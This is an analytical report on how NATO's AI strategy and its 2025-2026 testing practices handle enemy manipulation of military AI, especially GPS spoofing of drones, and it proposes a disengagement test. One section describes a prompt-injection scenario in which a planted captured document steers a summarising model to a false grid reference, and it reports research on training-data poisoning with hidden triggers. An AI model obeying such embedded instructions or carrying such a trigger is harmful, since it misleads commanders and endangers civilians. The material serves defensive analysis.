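The Board also has to cover very different systems, and a process is easier to apply to all of them than a pass mark. A team can define a use case and analyse threats whether it is building a program that labels documents or a drone that attacks lorries. Kunertova advises that NATO's framework for using AI in war should put military objectives ahead of abstract benchmarks, which is another reason not to use a single alliance-wide score.

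The main objection to self-assessment is that nobody independent checks the result. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that people can rely on a certified system because of the independent experts who examined it, the reputation of the accredited organisation, and the criteria they applied. A self-assessment can supply only the criteria. Omissions are a bigger worry than dishonesty, because engineers who did not think of slow drift when they designed the alarm will probably not think of it when they fill in the form. A checklist can remind them to test for known hazards such as fog, but they need someone else to look for what they missed before an opponent does.

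Allies may ignore the Board's tools because they are sovereign, but that does not explain why the NATO Enterprise should rely on self-assessment. NATO runs the Enterprise's projects itself, so it could have one command's specialists test another's systems by attacking them, without asking any Ally to give up control over its weapons.

The history of the standard also weakens the argument from speed. More than two years after the deadline, NATO's timeline still did not record the standard's completion, and firms that wanted to follow it had no public text. In 2024 Nguyen listed the fact that technology was developing faster than rules and standards as one of the main challenges.

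The variety of uses supports a graduated scheme better than a uniformly light one, even though it is the best argument for a light approach. The Defense Innovation Board had already proposed in 2019 that assurance should rise with the stakes. Under such a scheme, a self-assessment might be enough for the document program, while the drone would also need testing by an outside red team. NATO's published description of the standard does not include this grading. A commander who borrows another Ally's drone might therefore receive a completed form showing that the spoofing alarm worked on all 40 test flights, and would still have to ask how quickly the false position had moved.

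## What the 2024 revised strategy changed

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at the Washington summit in July 2024. By then, NATO had published no certification standard, and interference with satellite navigation was spreading around the Baltic. The strategy's published summary covers testing in more depth than the 2021 summary but has less on enemies who manipulate Allied AI. It leaves the six principles unchanged.

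NATO revised the strategy mainly for reasons other than manipulation. In May 2024 Nguyen, an adviser at NATO headquarters, described the coming text as having "a focus on accelerating responsible adoption". The strategy's summary opens with generative AI (models that produce text, code, images and sound), which NATO wants to use "as soon as possible" where applicable.

| Matter | Summary of October 2021 | Summary of July 2024 |
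|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of Allied AI | Allies and NATO "must strive" to protect the use of AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage" | "Adversarial interference" appears in a heading, with no specific safeguards for Allied systems below it |
| Testing and certification | National test centres "could support" NATO's AI ambition; Allies and NATO "should develop" security certification requirements, with audits for "stress-testing" | NATO wants "key elements" of an alliance-wide TEVV landscape and a baseline recommendation on testing and certification |
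| The principles | Full wording of all six | Names of all six, with no wording and no amendment |

### The same six principles

In the 2024 summary, NATO recalls that Allies endorsed the principles in 2021, lists them by name, and calls several times for AI that is consistent with them. It does not reword them, so the 2021 wording is still the only published version. The summary does not mention spoofing, jamming or disengagement. It also does not define "unintended behaviour" under Governability, so an Ally can still argue that a spoofed drone is behaving as intended if it has no fault.

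The revision widened the principles' political support because Finland and Sweden, which both have to deal with interference around the Baltic, endorsed the revised strategy. Neither took part in the 2021 decision, since Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024.

NATO had good reasons not to reopen the wording of the principles. All 32 governments would have had to agree on every change, and NATO's announcement of the strategy (2024) listed implementing the principles first among the priorities. A definition of unintended behaviour might also fit better in a test procedure, though someone still has to write one. Specialists can update a procedure when an enemy changes methods, while a principle needs the approval of heads of government.

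### An enemy's AI and an enemy's interference

The 2021 section "Minimising Interference in Allied AI" dealt largely with manipulation and sabotage. The title of its 2024 counterpart, "Minimising adversarial interference and protecting against the adversarial use of AI", covers two different problems.

An enemy uses AI when, for example, it generates a convincing video of an Allied drone striking a school and spreads it through thousands of fake accounts. The drone and its software are unaffected, and Allied governments can respond by publishing evidence of where the drone was. An enemy manipulates Allied AI when it makes the drone's own systems err. This may not require AI, since an ordinary transmitter can send false satellite signals. Defences against manipulation include testing under attack, a second means of navigation and a safe fallback state.

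Kunertova discusses the two threats separately. Her list of attacks on military AI includes poisoning data, spoofing sensors and stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

The 2024 section has three paragraphs. In the first, NATO says emerging AI raises significant safety concerns, particularly for military use, and proposes to influence international norms and standards. The second covers disinformation, the weaponisation of gendered narratives, gender-based violence that technology makes easier, and information operations that could affect elections or demoralise armed forces. In the third, NATO calls for strategic foresight, such as planning for alternative scenarios. None of the paragraphs repeats the 2021 language on manipulation, sabotage or stress-testing.

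The two threats can overlap. A flood of AI-written posts might mislead both the public and the NATO software that tracks public opinion. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), a paper on how attackers copy AI models, describes using such a copy to plan attacks on military AI as "adversarial use of AI". In that sense, the second half of the section's title would also cover some manipulation. However, NATO lists protecting its own AI technologies and safeguarding against adversarial use of AI as separate aims, which suggests that it meant an enemy's own AI.

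NATO may still hold to the 2021 commitment on manipulation, because the unpublished full strategy may contain the measures that the title leads a reader to expect. Some published evidence also suggests continuity. NATO kept the 2021 aim to "protect and monitor our AI technologies" and added the management of related risks. Its February 2021 general strategy on emerging technologies aims to protect them and Allied innovation from "interference and manipulation", and in July 2026 NATO still described it as the overarching strategy in this field. That aim may concern espionage and hostile investment more than spoofed receivers. An engineer who wants a published NATO text that calls for stress-testing AI against an enemy still has to use the 2021 summary.

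### What NATO added on testing

NATO wants "key elements" of an alliance-wide TEVV landscape. "Landscape" presumably covers test centres, their staff and methods, and some way for one Ally to use another's results, though NATO does not define the word. The elements are to draw on test centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO agency that runs competitions for companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses.

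DIANA had already expanded its network from 90 test centres to 182 in March 2024, and its centres and accelerator sites covered 28 Allied countries. But DIANA supports many technologies besides AI, so the total does not show how many centres could test a classifier, or test a drone against a false signal that gradually leads it off course.

Breaking Defense called the new testing passages "much more detailed and directive" than those of 2021. It pointed out that test centres which "could support" NATO's ambition in 2021 had become a network that NATO "will utilize". That verb is firmer, but most of the other additions are not duties:

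- The TEVV landscape is an aim. NATO lists it under "Desired outcomes", along with a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes, and sets no date for any of them.
- The use of DIANA's test centres is a decision about means. It settles where some of the work will happen, but does not oblige an Ally to send a drone there.
- The passage on testers and certifiers admits a gap. NATO "needs to strengthen its understanding" of which testing services, skilled testers, AI safety bodies and certification functions exist and how mature they are.
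- The baseline recommendation on testing and certification is a further aim, which depends on closing that gap and gaining access to laboratories. Even once NATO has written it, it will be a recommendation.
- The passage on test facilities states a need. They "need to be able to determine" whether an application can be used safely and in accordance with the principles, which implies that some could not do so in 2024.

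The 2021 reliability clause, under which testing "will" take place, is therefore still the closest thing to a duty to test. In one respect the 2024 text is more cautious than the 2021 text. In 2021 NATO stated that its AI test centres "will develop best practices for Allies", but in 2024 it first needed to find out who could test AI. This suggests that progress had been slow, though it may just be a more realistic view of the work.

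The revised strategy is firmer about adoption. NATO wants "measurable steps" to integrate AI into Allied forces, through commitments in its defence planning process, in which Allies agree what forces each of them should provide. The summary has no equivalent for testing, so a government could have a target for introducing AI systems without having one for finding out how an enemy might deceive them.

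The most demanding addition is the need for facilities that can judge an application against the principles, because the principles don't define what counts as passing. A test centre could record how the drone responds to a drifting position or a jammed link, but it would have to decide for itself which responses satisfy reliability and governability, so two centres could run identical trials and reach opposite conclusions.

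NATO adds that such facilities can test applications under varied "technological, procedural and operational conditions". An Ally could reasonably cite this to support trials in which a jammer is running and a crew follows its real instructions for suspected spoofing. But the phrase does not mention an enemy, and changes in weather and terrain would also satisfy it.

### General-purpose models and "well-defined use cases"

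In 2024 NATO distinguished narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from frontier or foundation models, which can perform many complex ones. It did not change the reliability clause, under which every AI application will have "explicit, well-defined use cases". That requirement is much harder to apply to a model that can summarise a report, write code or draft an order, depending on the prompt, than to a classifier that sorts vehicles.

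Suppose an army's intelligence staff use a language model to summarise reports and captured documents, and a drone unit takes its search area from the summary. The use case is easy to define, but the reports and documents can contain any text. An enemy could leave a document for Allied troops to find, containing an instruction to give a different grid reference for a supply depot. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The drone would then fly to the wrong village, and its spoofing alarm would not go off because the satellite signals were genuine.

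A classifier can do little wrong beyond mislabelling an image, such as mistaking a lorry for a bus, but a general-purpose model keeps its other abilities even when an army gives it a single task. An instruction hidden in the material it processes, such as a captured document, can make it use those abilities. The risk grows if the model is an agent, meaning that it can act through other software, because the instruction might then lead it to send a message or alter a database.

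Poisoning is a concern too, because developers train these models on huge amounts of public text that nobody can check in full. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of various sizes. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but poisoning it did not take more documents. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is easier to notice than a wrong grid reference, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Even so, the result suggests that a large training set will not reliably dilute text planted by an enemy.

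An enemy may also copy a model by sending it many queries and training a substitute on the answers. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* showed that defences that monitor each client separately fail when several clients coordinate.

Kunertova argues that the vulnerabilities military AI creates are not fundamentally different in kind from existing cyber risks, although the consequences can be worse. Prompt injection partly fits this view, since attackers have long slipped commands into the data that websites pass to their databases. But programmers can prevent most of those database attacks by strictly separating commands from data, and today's language models lack an equally strict separation.

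The use-case requirement can still help because it applies to applications rather than to models. An Ally can limit which documents the model reads, deny it access to other software, and have someone check every grid reference against the original report. Testers can then try to make that whole arrangement fail. But their results will not apply if another unit uses the same model to draft orders, and may be out of date as soon as the supplier updates the model. Read strictly, the clause requires a separate definition for each new use and new tests after each update. An army that wants these models quickly will be tempted to define one broad use, such as "staff support", and test it lightly.

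Keeping the model on a closed network makes it harder for outsiders to query it or tamper with it, but the army's own staff can still bring in the enemy's document. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that US defence and intelligence agencies discouraged staff from using public chatbots for work, partly because of poisoned data, and that the Pentagon was developing its own models in what one officer called "cages".

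Governability is no easier to apply. A model that follows the planted sentence is following an instruction, as its developers built it to do. The commander never intended it to follow the enemy's instructions, but an Ally could again argue that nothing has malfunctioned. Switching the model off is simple and safe if somebody notices the wrong grid reference in time.

NATO has since moved further towards such systems. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), NATO leaders said they were "adopting powerful AI models", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO allies reaffirm commitment to Article 5 of Washington Treaty*. At a NATO conference in Izmir in November 2026, Admiral Pierre Vandier, head of Allied Command Transformation, called trust, including trust in AI agents, "the most important thing", according to The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare*.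 NATO's list of milestones up to July 2026 includes no AI strategy after the 2024 revision, so the published rule for these systems is still a clause from 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

### Reactions to the revision

Early commentary paid little attention to manipulation of Allied AI. Breaking Defense remarked on NATO's relative optimism about generative AI and noted that the summary left open how NATO should use it. RUSI's *The Need for a Strategic Approach to Disinformation and AI-Driven Threats* (2024), by Ann Fitz-Gerald and Halyna Padalko, treated the strategy mainly as a text on disinformation. The paper welcomed the strategy's strong language but criticised it for ignoring how Allies might use AI to counter disinformation. This focus is understandable, since the summary describes disinformation in more detail than any other threat.

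The Center for AI Policy's *NATO Updates AI Strategy and Includes Emphasis on AI Safety* (2024) welcomed the attention to safety but called NATO's framework and others like it "more aspirational than concrete". The advocacy group wanted NATO and similar organisations to turn these frameworks into specific policies. The criticism applies to most of the strategy's passages on testing, but less to the decision to use DIANA's centres.

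The NATO Parliamentary Assembly addressed the subject in its resolution 495. Its members come from Allied parliaments, and it is institutionally separate from NATO. The Assembly can use resolutions to urge governments to act, but it cannot amend the strategy or settle what "unintended behaviour" means. Its members may have more influence in their own parliaments, where they can ask a defence minister whether anyone has tested the army's drones against spoofing.

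*NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a study of the alliance's approach to innovation, describes NATO's principles for AI and three other technology fields as informal codes that spread "soft norms", or shared expectations without legal force. It also reports that joint testing has led to new NATO standardization agreements in areas such as aerial and ground robotics. Allies can commit to a specific standard in such agreements, so a minimum test for drones under spoofing might have a better chance of adoption there than in another revision of the AI strategy.

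## How member states are expected to test, 2025 to 2026

NATO leaves the testing of strike drones almost entirely to the Allies that buy them. Since June 2025 it has also asked Allies to adopt new technology faster, and it has set target times for adoption, opened shared test ranges and launched a marketplace for counter-drone equipment. No published rule requires an Ally to find out what its drone does when an enemy spoofs it. The most specific NATO text on the subject is a July 2026 enquiry to industry about drones that detect spoofing and continue to the target.

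### Twelve months to test and integrate

Allied leaders endorsed NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) at the Hague summit on 25 June 2025. Under the plan, Allies should adopt new technological products "in general within 24 months", counted from when they identify a need to when their forces are using the product. Market research should take about three months. Once an Ally has found possible solutions, TEVV and integration together should take about 12 months. A footnote allows the overall timeline to vary with the product's type and maturity.

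Integration includes work such as connecting the drone to the army's networks. If integration takes eight of the twelve months, testers have four left, which may not include winter.

Allies also agree to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks". NATO does not define either, but an acquisition risk is presumably the risk of buying something that turns out to be useless, and a procedural risk is presumably the risk of shortening or skipping a customary step. Accepting these risks is not the same as accepting that a drone may strike the wrong village, but the skipped step could be the trial that would have shown that the alarm misses a false position when it drifts slowly.

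In the same passage, NATO requires Allies to adopt new products in accordance with international law and the Principles of Responsible Use. The 2021 reliability clause therefore still applies, including its commitment to testing throughout the life cycle. The plan adds no tests and sets no minimum result. NATO acknowledges that Allies develop capabilities "almost entirely" at national level and makes Allies responsible for carrying out the plan.

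Allies are also to speed up the recognition of each other's certification standards, on a voluntary basis. If Latvia accepted a Dutch certificate for a drone, it could avoid months of repeated trials, but anything the Dutch testers had left out would remain untested.

### Ranges, Task Force X and badges

The plan's Innovation Ranges are standing facilities where companies can test products repeatedly in simulated operational conditions. NATO counts five pilot ranges: uncrewed systems in Latvia, cyber in Estonia, connectivity led jointly by Finland and Sweden, underwater systems in Italy and shallow waters in the Netherlands. Press reports often list six because they count host countries.

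Task Force X comes later in a product's development. It places mature technology alongside conventional forces in deployed units, so crews can find problems that do not appear on a test range. For example, a drone might pass every trial in Latvia but then trigger constant false alarms near a friendly warship's transmitters.

An Innovation Badge marks products that have been through such activities. In the plan, NATO calls it a "seal of approval" for suppliers, but UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* quotes a senior NATO official as saying "It's not a certification" at a briefing in Riga in May 2026. He described it as assurance from a trusted party that a system performs as described, and compared it with the Common Criteria used in computer security. Under that scheme, a laboratory checks a product against written security claims, and a buyer has to read the claims to know what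 the laboratory checked.

The badge will score a system from one to ten for each use case, such as protecting a convoy or a border, instead of giving it a single pass or fail. Observers from other ranges are to attend the tests so that a seven in Latvia means the same as a seven in Italy. The score applies only to the configuration tested. Significant changes will require new tests, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace*, and in May NATO was still negotiating with Allies over which updates count as minor.

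That is a sensible answer to software that changes every few weeks, provided the line between minor and major updates is drawn in the right place. An update to a drone's navigation software might alter ten lines of code and double the position error it tolerates before raising an alarm. Engineers would call the update minor, but an enemy could shift the drone's calculated position twice as far without setting off the alarm.

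The badge scheme starts with counter-drone systems, so it would not at first cover the strike drone. Its use cases describe what a system protects. The test procedure, which NATO has not published, would have to cover an enemy's methods of deception. NATO expected to award the first pilot badges in September 2026 but does not appear to have announced any.

### The first campaign in Latvia

The Latvian range held its first TEVV campaign from 9 to 13 March 2026 at the Sēlija training area. Seventeen companies, four of them Ukrainian, brought drones and counter-drone systems. *UAS and C-UAS tested at NATO Innovation Range in Latvia* (Rozouvan, 2026) mentions one of these systems, the Raven X4, an interceptor from the German firm RDC Systems. NATO is basing the test method partly on a civilian European standard for counter-drone equipment, which it has been adapting with Latvia, the Netherlands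 and the United Kingdom.

It is unclear whether companies tested spoofing. NATO's announcement says the site lets companies test "electronic warfare solutions" in the open, which could mean jammers alone. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *NATO’s Innovation Range for uncrewed systems held in Sēlija* (2026) uses almost the same words. Army Recognition's *NATO Launches First Counter-Drone Test Campaign in Latvia to Boost Air Defense* (2026) reports that companies used both jamming and spoofing against drones, including drones that relied on satellite navigation, but it cites no source for this detail other than NATO's announcement.

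If companies did use spoofing, they used it as a defence. Such a trial tests whether a transmitter can send an intruding drone off course. It could also show, for example, whether the drone's software detected the spoofing and what it did next, but only if somebody recorded data from the drone.

Neither NATO nor Latvia has published pass criteria or results by system. The only overall figure comes from Major Modris Kairišs, head of Latvia's Autonomous Systems Competence Centre. He said that more than 90 per cent of the electronic warfare products failed in the first round, according to UK Defence Journal's *Latvia drone range pushing NATO industry to meet reality*. Many of the products were designed to stop commercial drones, but the range used heavily modified battlefield drones that hopped between unusual radio frequencies.

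This is striking evidence for the value of testing against a realistic opponent. Most of the failures were in equipment designed to attack drones, and the drones themselves withstood the interference, so the test does not show that Allied drones are easy to deceive. Kairišs did not say how many products were tested or what counted as failure.

Several of the electronic warfare firms then declined to return for the second round because they feared for their reputations. Kairišs thought they had misunderstood the purpose of the range, which is to improve products rather than sell them. Their absence will also make later rounds hard to interpret. If the weakest firms stay away, the average result will rise even when no product has improved.

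Companies do receive detailed assessments in private. *In Latvia's pine forests, NATO's drone future takes shape* (Tidey, 2026) describes Ukrainian operators comparing competing systems side by side at an earlier event before the firms got their results. The head of RDC Systems was pleased that NATO's radar had confirmed his drone's speed, a result he could now use in marketing. A firm whose drone had flown towards a false position would have less reason to publicise the finding.

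Public demonstrations provide only small samples. At Sēlija in May, one interceptor hit its target, missed, and then hit again, according to Defense News' *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe’s counter-drone* (2026). Two hits in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 9 and 99 per cent.

A fifth Latvian campaign, which NATO (2026) lists on its events calendar for 7 December 2026, may come closer to the drone's problem. Its subjects include alternatives to GPS and similar global navigation systems. The campaign would therefore test an alternative to the spoofed receiver, but the calendar entry does not mention spoofing.

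### The counter-drone marketplace

At the Ankara summit in July 2026, Allies announced NATO's Drone Edge, under which they plan to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years. NATO promised a marketplace of systems that would be "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible, and available for purchase".

The marketplace opened on 5 November with 16 systems from five companies. Nearly 100 had applied, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Franco-Ukrainian Alta Ares wins 6 of 16 NATO counter-drone system lots*. Allies can order from the catalogue without another tender and, according to Shephard Media's *Can NATO’s CUAS marketplace turn urgent demand into deliveries?*, without an evaluation of their own.

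The NATO Communications and Information Agency assessed the systems against four scenarios, which UA.News' *NATO launches marketplace with 16 counter-drone systems* (2026) describes:

- an area up to three kilometres across, such as an airbase
- a 20-kilometre stretch of border
- a convoy up to 300 metres long, moving at up to 50 kilometres an hour
- a single valuable site, such as a command post

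These dimensions are far more specific than anything in the principles, and they show that NATO can write a measurable scenario for a purchase. The published descriptions do not include an enemy who tries to deceive the defending system. This threat is realistic because Alta Ares, which won six of the 16 lots, relies on AI in its interceptors. An attacker could send cheap decoys that the software mistakes for attack drones, or alter a real drone's appearance until the software ignores it.

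"NATO-tested" is also a broad term. According to Anews' *NATO launches counter-drone marketplace to speed up access to defense technologies* (2026), the agency (NCIA) relied on experience from military exercises and from innovation activities run by NATO and individual states. Some of these exercises and activities may be demanding. At an August 2026 exercise, NCIA measured detection speed, tracking continuity and data accuracy. A system could do well on the first two while tracking a decoy.

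NATO has set aside €3.1 million for Allies and its own commands to test the systems further, or about €194,000 per system if divided equally. An Ally with doubts about a system could use the money to hire a red team. One test at the time of purchase would not be enough, because the framework contracts last 18 months and, according to the London School of Economics paper, electronic warfare can counter new uncrewed systems after six months.

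### Drones that notice spoofing and carry on

The July 2026 enquiry came from the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC), a NATO–Ukraine body in Bydgoszcz, Poland. JATEC (2026) asked companies about navigation for one-way attack drones that fly more than 100 kilometres into heavy interference and destroy themselves on their target. It described a primary layer that resists interference with satellite signals, for example with an antenna that ignores the direction from which a jammer transmits. A fallback layer uses motion sensors and compares the terrain below with stored images.

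An automatic "Health Monitor" must detect spoofing or the loss of signals and immediately switch from one layer to the other. A NATO text therefore now includes spoofing detection among the capabilities a drone should have, although the text is only a request for information and JATEC made no commitment to buy anything. In its technical profile, success means that the drone continues its mission, and the profile contains no abort function or warning to an operator.

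Switching to a fallback layer is compatible with the governability clause, which gives disengagement only as an example of a corrective step. But the switch can fail in a way an outside observer would not notice. Many navigation systems use satellite positions to correct the drift of their motion sensors. If the monitor takes ten minutes to recognise a gradual falsification of the satellite positions, the system will have been applying false corrections all that time, and the fallback layer will start from the wrong position.

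A NATO competition for strike drones had a similar emphasis. Its winner, the Czech firm LPP, told Business Insider that NATO required drones to be able to get through enemy jamming, according to Antena 3's *Dronele care pot lovi fără GPS, lecția războiului din Ucraina*. LPP has an interest in presenting the contest this way because its drone navigates by camera and AI, without a link to an operator.

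NATO is also developing GANDALF-4, a prototype sensor that detects, classifies and locates jamming and spoofing. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO tests system against GNSS jamming* describes trials on Finnish platforms at sea and in the air. A unit with this sensor nearby could tell whether a drone's alarm was caused by an enemy transmitter or a faulty receiver.

### "With consideration for" the principles

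NATO's *Alliance Digital Strategy*, from January 2026, calls for NATO to promote and accelerate the wide use of AI in its digital services "with consideration for" the Principles of Responsible Use. In 2021, Allies and NATO committed to ensuring that their AI applications would be "in accordance with" those principles. On its face, the new phrase is weaker, because an official can consider a principle and then decide not to follow it.

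The phrase probably does not lower the 2021 commitment, and may just be loose wording in a sentence about speed. The strategy covers information and communications services and does not purport to amend the AI strategy. It also lists "adhering to principles of responsible use" among NATO's digital priorities. The adoption plan of June 2025, which covers drones more directly, also requires accordance with those principles.

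The strategy also binds Allies less than it binds the NATO Enterprise, whose bodies "shall strive" to apply it. It is advisory for Allies until they join a shared network for a NATO-led operation, when it becomes mandatory. That requirement would not cover a Polish drone that reports only to a Polish unit. If the drone sends target locations through an alliance network to a Dutch battery, the requirement applies to the digital services Poland contributes, though its main purpose is to make the services work together.

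NATO's planned indicators of progress are worrying because none of them measures compliance with the principles. They cover how much AI improves operational effectiveness and how well NATO's services build in security and privacy controls, though NATO intends to add other indicators later. A programme manager who has to report gains from AI but not tests of governability will spend more time on the gains.

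### The burden on the United States and Latvia

In the United States, much of the work falls on the team that develops or buys the system. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office offers the *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*, a self-evaluation resource for AI projects at any stage. It helps programme managers, developers, buyers, lawyers and end users check a project against the department's AI ethical principles and their own tolerance of risk. A careful team could use it to notice that it had not planned a spoofing trial, but would still have to run the trial itself.

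In autumn 2024 the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, Matthew Johnson, said that his office had developed a version of the toolkit with NATO and matched it to the alliance's principles, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. That version was not public, and the Review Board had published no toolkit by then. Johnson hoped that similar procedures would eventually let one country accept another's certification of a model without repeating the work.

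DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing the adversarial testing that a questionnaire cannot cover. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a red team to attack AI-enabled ground and air systems in operational tests. The team is to combine attacks on the AI itself with physical deception, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. This suits the drone, because an enemy could spoof its receiver, jam its link and paint a pattern on a lorry within the same hour. As a research programme, SABER can produce methods and skilled attackers, but other officials decide which drones must be tested against them.

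The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems required realistic tests to show that such weapons would work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. This requirement is much closer to a duty to test for spoofing than NATO's reliability clause is.

In the department's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, Pete Hegseth, who heads what is now called the Department of War, wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He listed rules on testing and certification among the possible obstacles to fielding AI, and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The ethical principles and the directive on autonomy are both department policy, so the board could in theory waive parts of either. In May 2025, Hegseth had cut the staff of the department's independent testing office by roughly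 half.

The strategy did not repeal the ethical principles, and CDAO still builds its toolkit around them. How far they are applied in practice now depends more on individual programme managers, who can cite them to justify a month of spoofing trials or ask for a waiver to skip the trials.

Latvia has put more of the work in one place, with Kairišs's centre both buying drones for the state and hosting the NATO range. The government has allowed the centre to bypass normal procurement timelines and has exempted the range from standard restrictions on airspace and electronic warfare tests. The centre can arrange a trial in days, while some other European countries need months. The standard restrictions exist for good reason, since a false satellite signal spreads beyond the training area, but they also make realistic spoofing trials rare.

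An advantage of this arrangement is that the people who sign contracts have watched the products fail. It may also put them under pressure, because the same office has to both deliver drones quickly and judge whether they are ready. The published accounts do not mention an independent body that reviews the office's judgment, or a spoofing test that a Latvian drone must pass.

Latvia has particular reason to care about fallback states, because stray drones have put it at risk. In May 2026, Ukrainian drones repeatedly entered its airspace, probably because Russian jamming had diverted them, according to Defense News.

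Kairišs also recommends that manufacturers make radio links, software and sensors easy to replace, because these age fastest. This is good advice for keeping up with an enemy, but it means that the parts most relevant to spoofing will change most often, and each change could invalidate the last test.

### A test of disengagement under spoofing

NATO has published no test of whether a drone disengages properly when an enemy spoofs it. The following illustrative design is not a NATO requirement, and its numerical limit is invented.

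| Measure | Conditions | What testers record |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | False positions that jump, and others that drift at several speeds | Share of flights with an alarm before the true error reaches 200 metres |
| False alarms | Genuine signals in open country, among buildings and near a friendly jammer | Alarms per 100 flights |
| Time to disengage | Alarms during the search and during the final approach | Seconds from the start of spoofing to the alarm, and from the alarm to a locked weapon |
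| Behaviour without a link | Radio jammed before, during and after the alarm | Whether the weapon locks, and what the drone does next |
| Fallback state | False signals that continue after the drone disengages | Where the drone ends up, and whether it can still do harm |

Testers need to know the drone's true position throughout the flight, which they could track with radar or ground cameras, because the drone's own log will contain the false position. They also need to mix spoofed and clean flights without telling the crew which is which, because an operator who expects spoofing will check the map much more closely than one on a routine flight.

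*NATO tests counter-drone playbook amid real-life jamming in Romania* (Defense News, 2024) describes a deception that was easy to spot. During a NATO exercise in Romania in 2024, a drone's hand controller showed a position in Crimea while the drone was still at the exercise. An alarm that detects a jump of hundreds of kilometres may miss a drift of 45 metres a minute, so testers should report the results for each speed separately, because an average over all flights would hide the difference.

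The same test should also measure false alarms, because a designer can improve detection simply by making the alarm more sensitive. A drone that raises the alarm on every flight would detect all spoofing but be useless. The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on the consequences of turning back and of carrying on, which differ between a strike drone and a missile-defence battery.

Time to disengage includes the time it takes for the software to detect the problem, for the operator to understand the warning and decide, and for the command to reach the drone. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers about 550 metres in the 20 seconds an operator might spend comparing a road with a map. On final approach the operator may not have that long, so testers should find the last moment at which an abort command still works.

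The trials without a link test decisions that people made before take-off. Testers should jam the radio at different moments, because a drone that behaves well when it loses the link first may behave badly when it loses it halfway through an abort. The false signal must continue after the link is lost, because many return-to-base demonstrations would look much worse if the transmitter stayed on.

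If the drone switches to another means of navigation instead of disengaging, testers can use the same trials and also measure how far its new position estimate is from its true position just after the switch. A laboratory can run many of these trials at little cost, and without disturbing airliners, by feeding false signals into the receiver through a cable. Flights are still necessary because the cable trials leave out the antenna, the crew and signal reflections from the ground.

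### How many trials are enough

If the drone fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some limit, testers need enough trials without a failure that a drone at that limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 5 per cent, testers need 59 trials without a failure, because 0.95^59 is about 0.049. For a limit of 1 per cent, they need 299, because 0.99^299 is also just under 0.05. With one failure, the same claims require 93 and 473 trials.

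Good drones also often fail the test. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. A testing office that promised to reject every drone with a single failure would soon come under pressure to call some failures irrelevant. It is better to decide in advance what counts as a failure and how many extra flights each failure requires.

The test runs must also be independent, which is hard to achieve. If testers play the same recorded false signal to the same software 59 times, they may learn little more than from the first run. They need to vary the weather, place, crew, equipment and details of the attack.

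Even then, the result covers only the attacks that the testers sampled. The drone might, for example, handle every sudden jump in the false position but fail whenever that position drifts slowly. If testers pick attacks at random from a list on which one in 100 is a slow drift, the drone's failure rate in the test is 1 per cent, and it has a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 flights without a failure. An enemy who discovers the weakness will use slow drift every time, raising the failure rate to 100 per cent.

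Dividing the flights among types of attack helps with known weaknesses. If testers run 50 flights against each of six types, 300 in all, and see no failures, they can put the failure rate for each type below about 5.8 per cent. More flights against the same six types would not cover a seventh type, which only a red team that is free to change its methods is likely to find.

### Speed and the case for repeated field tests

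The obvious criticism of NATO's new approach is that buying quickly undermines assurance. Even 59 flights in each of several conditions could fill much of a twelve-month period that also has to include integration. A speaker at a February 2026 briefing at NATO headquarters told UK Defence Journal that 24 months could be too long in some cases and that buyers could acquire commercial off-the-shelf products within six to nine months. Under that pressure, buyers will be inclined to accept a catalogue entry instead of running their own trials, and suppliers will be inclined to offer the evidence they already have.

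Defenders of the approach can reply that slow certification gives little protection against an enemy who adapts, because a certificate that takes two years may cover the transmitters in use two years ago. For example, many of the electronic warfare products that failed against modified drones during five days at Sēlija would probably have passed a careful test against the commercial drones they were designed for.

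Repeated tests can also find faults that a single thorough one misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certification team has a 70 per cent chance of finding a particular weakness and a shorter field campaign has a 40 per cent chance. After five campaigns, the chance that at least one has found it is about 92 per cent, provided that the firm brings the same system each time and the attackers try something new. If the firm stays away after a bad first round, the chance remains 40 per cent. If it replaces the software between rounds, some of the earlier results no longer apply, and the new version may have weaknesses of its own.

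The reply is therefore strong on finding faults but weaker on what happens afterwards. Latvia has not published evidence that the products that failed in March later improved, though some may well have. A company can treat a private assessment as advice, and a score from one to ten does not by itself keep a poor system off the market. NATO leaves each government to decide whether to buy.

An army that keeps its old tests can more easily combine speed with assurance. After each software update, engineers can rerun every earlier attack in the laboratory overnight, then spend a few days on the range testing new ones. A commander could receive the drone early, with its weapon locked whenever navigation is in doubt, and get wider permission to use it as evidence accumulates. An Ally could do this within NATO's 24 months. Before the first flight, it would have to decide which results would keep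 the drone away from populated areas and give someone outside the procurement office the authority to enforce that decision.
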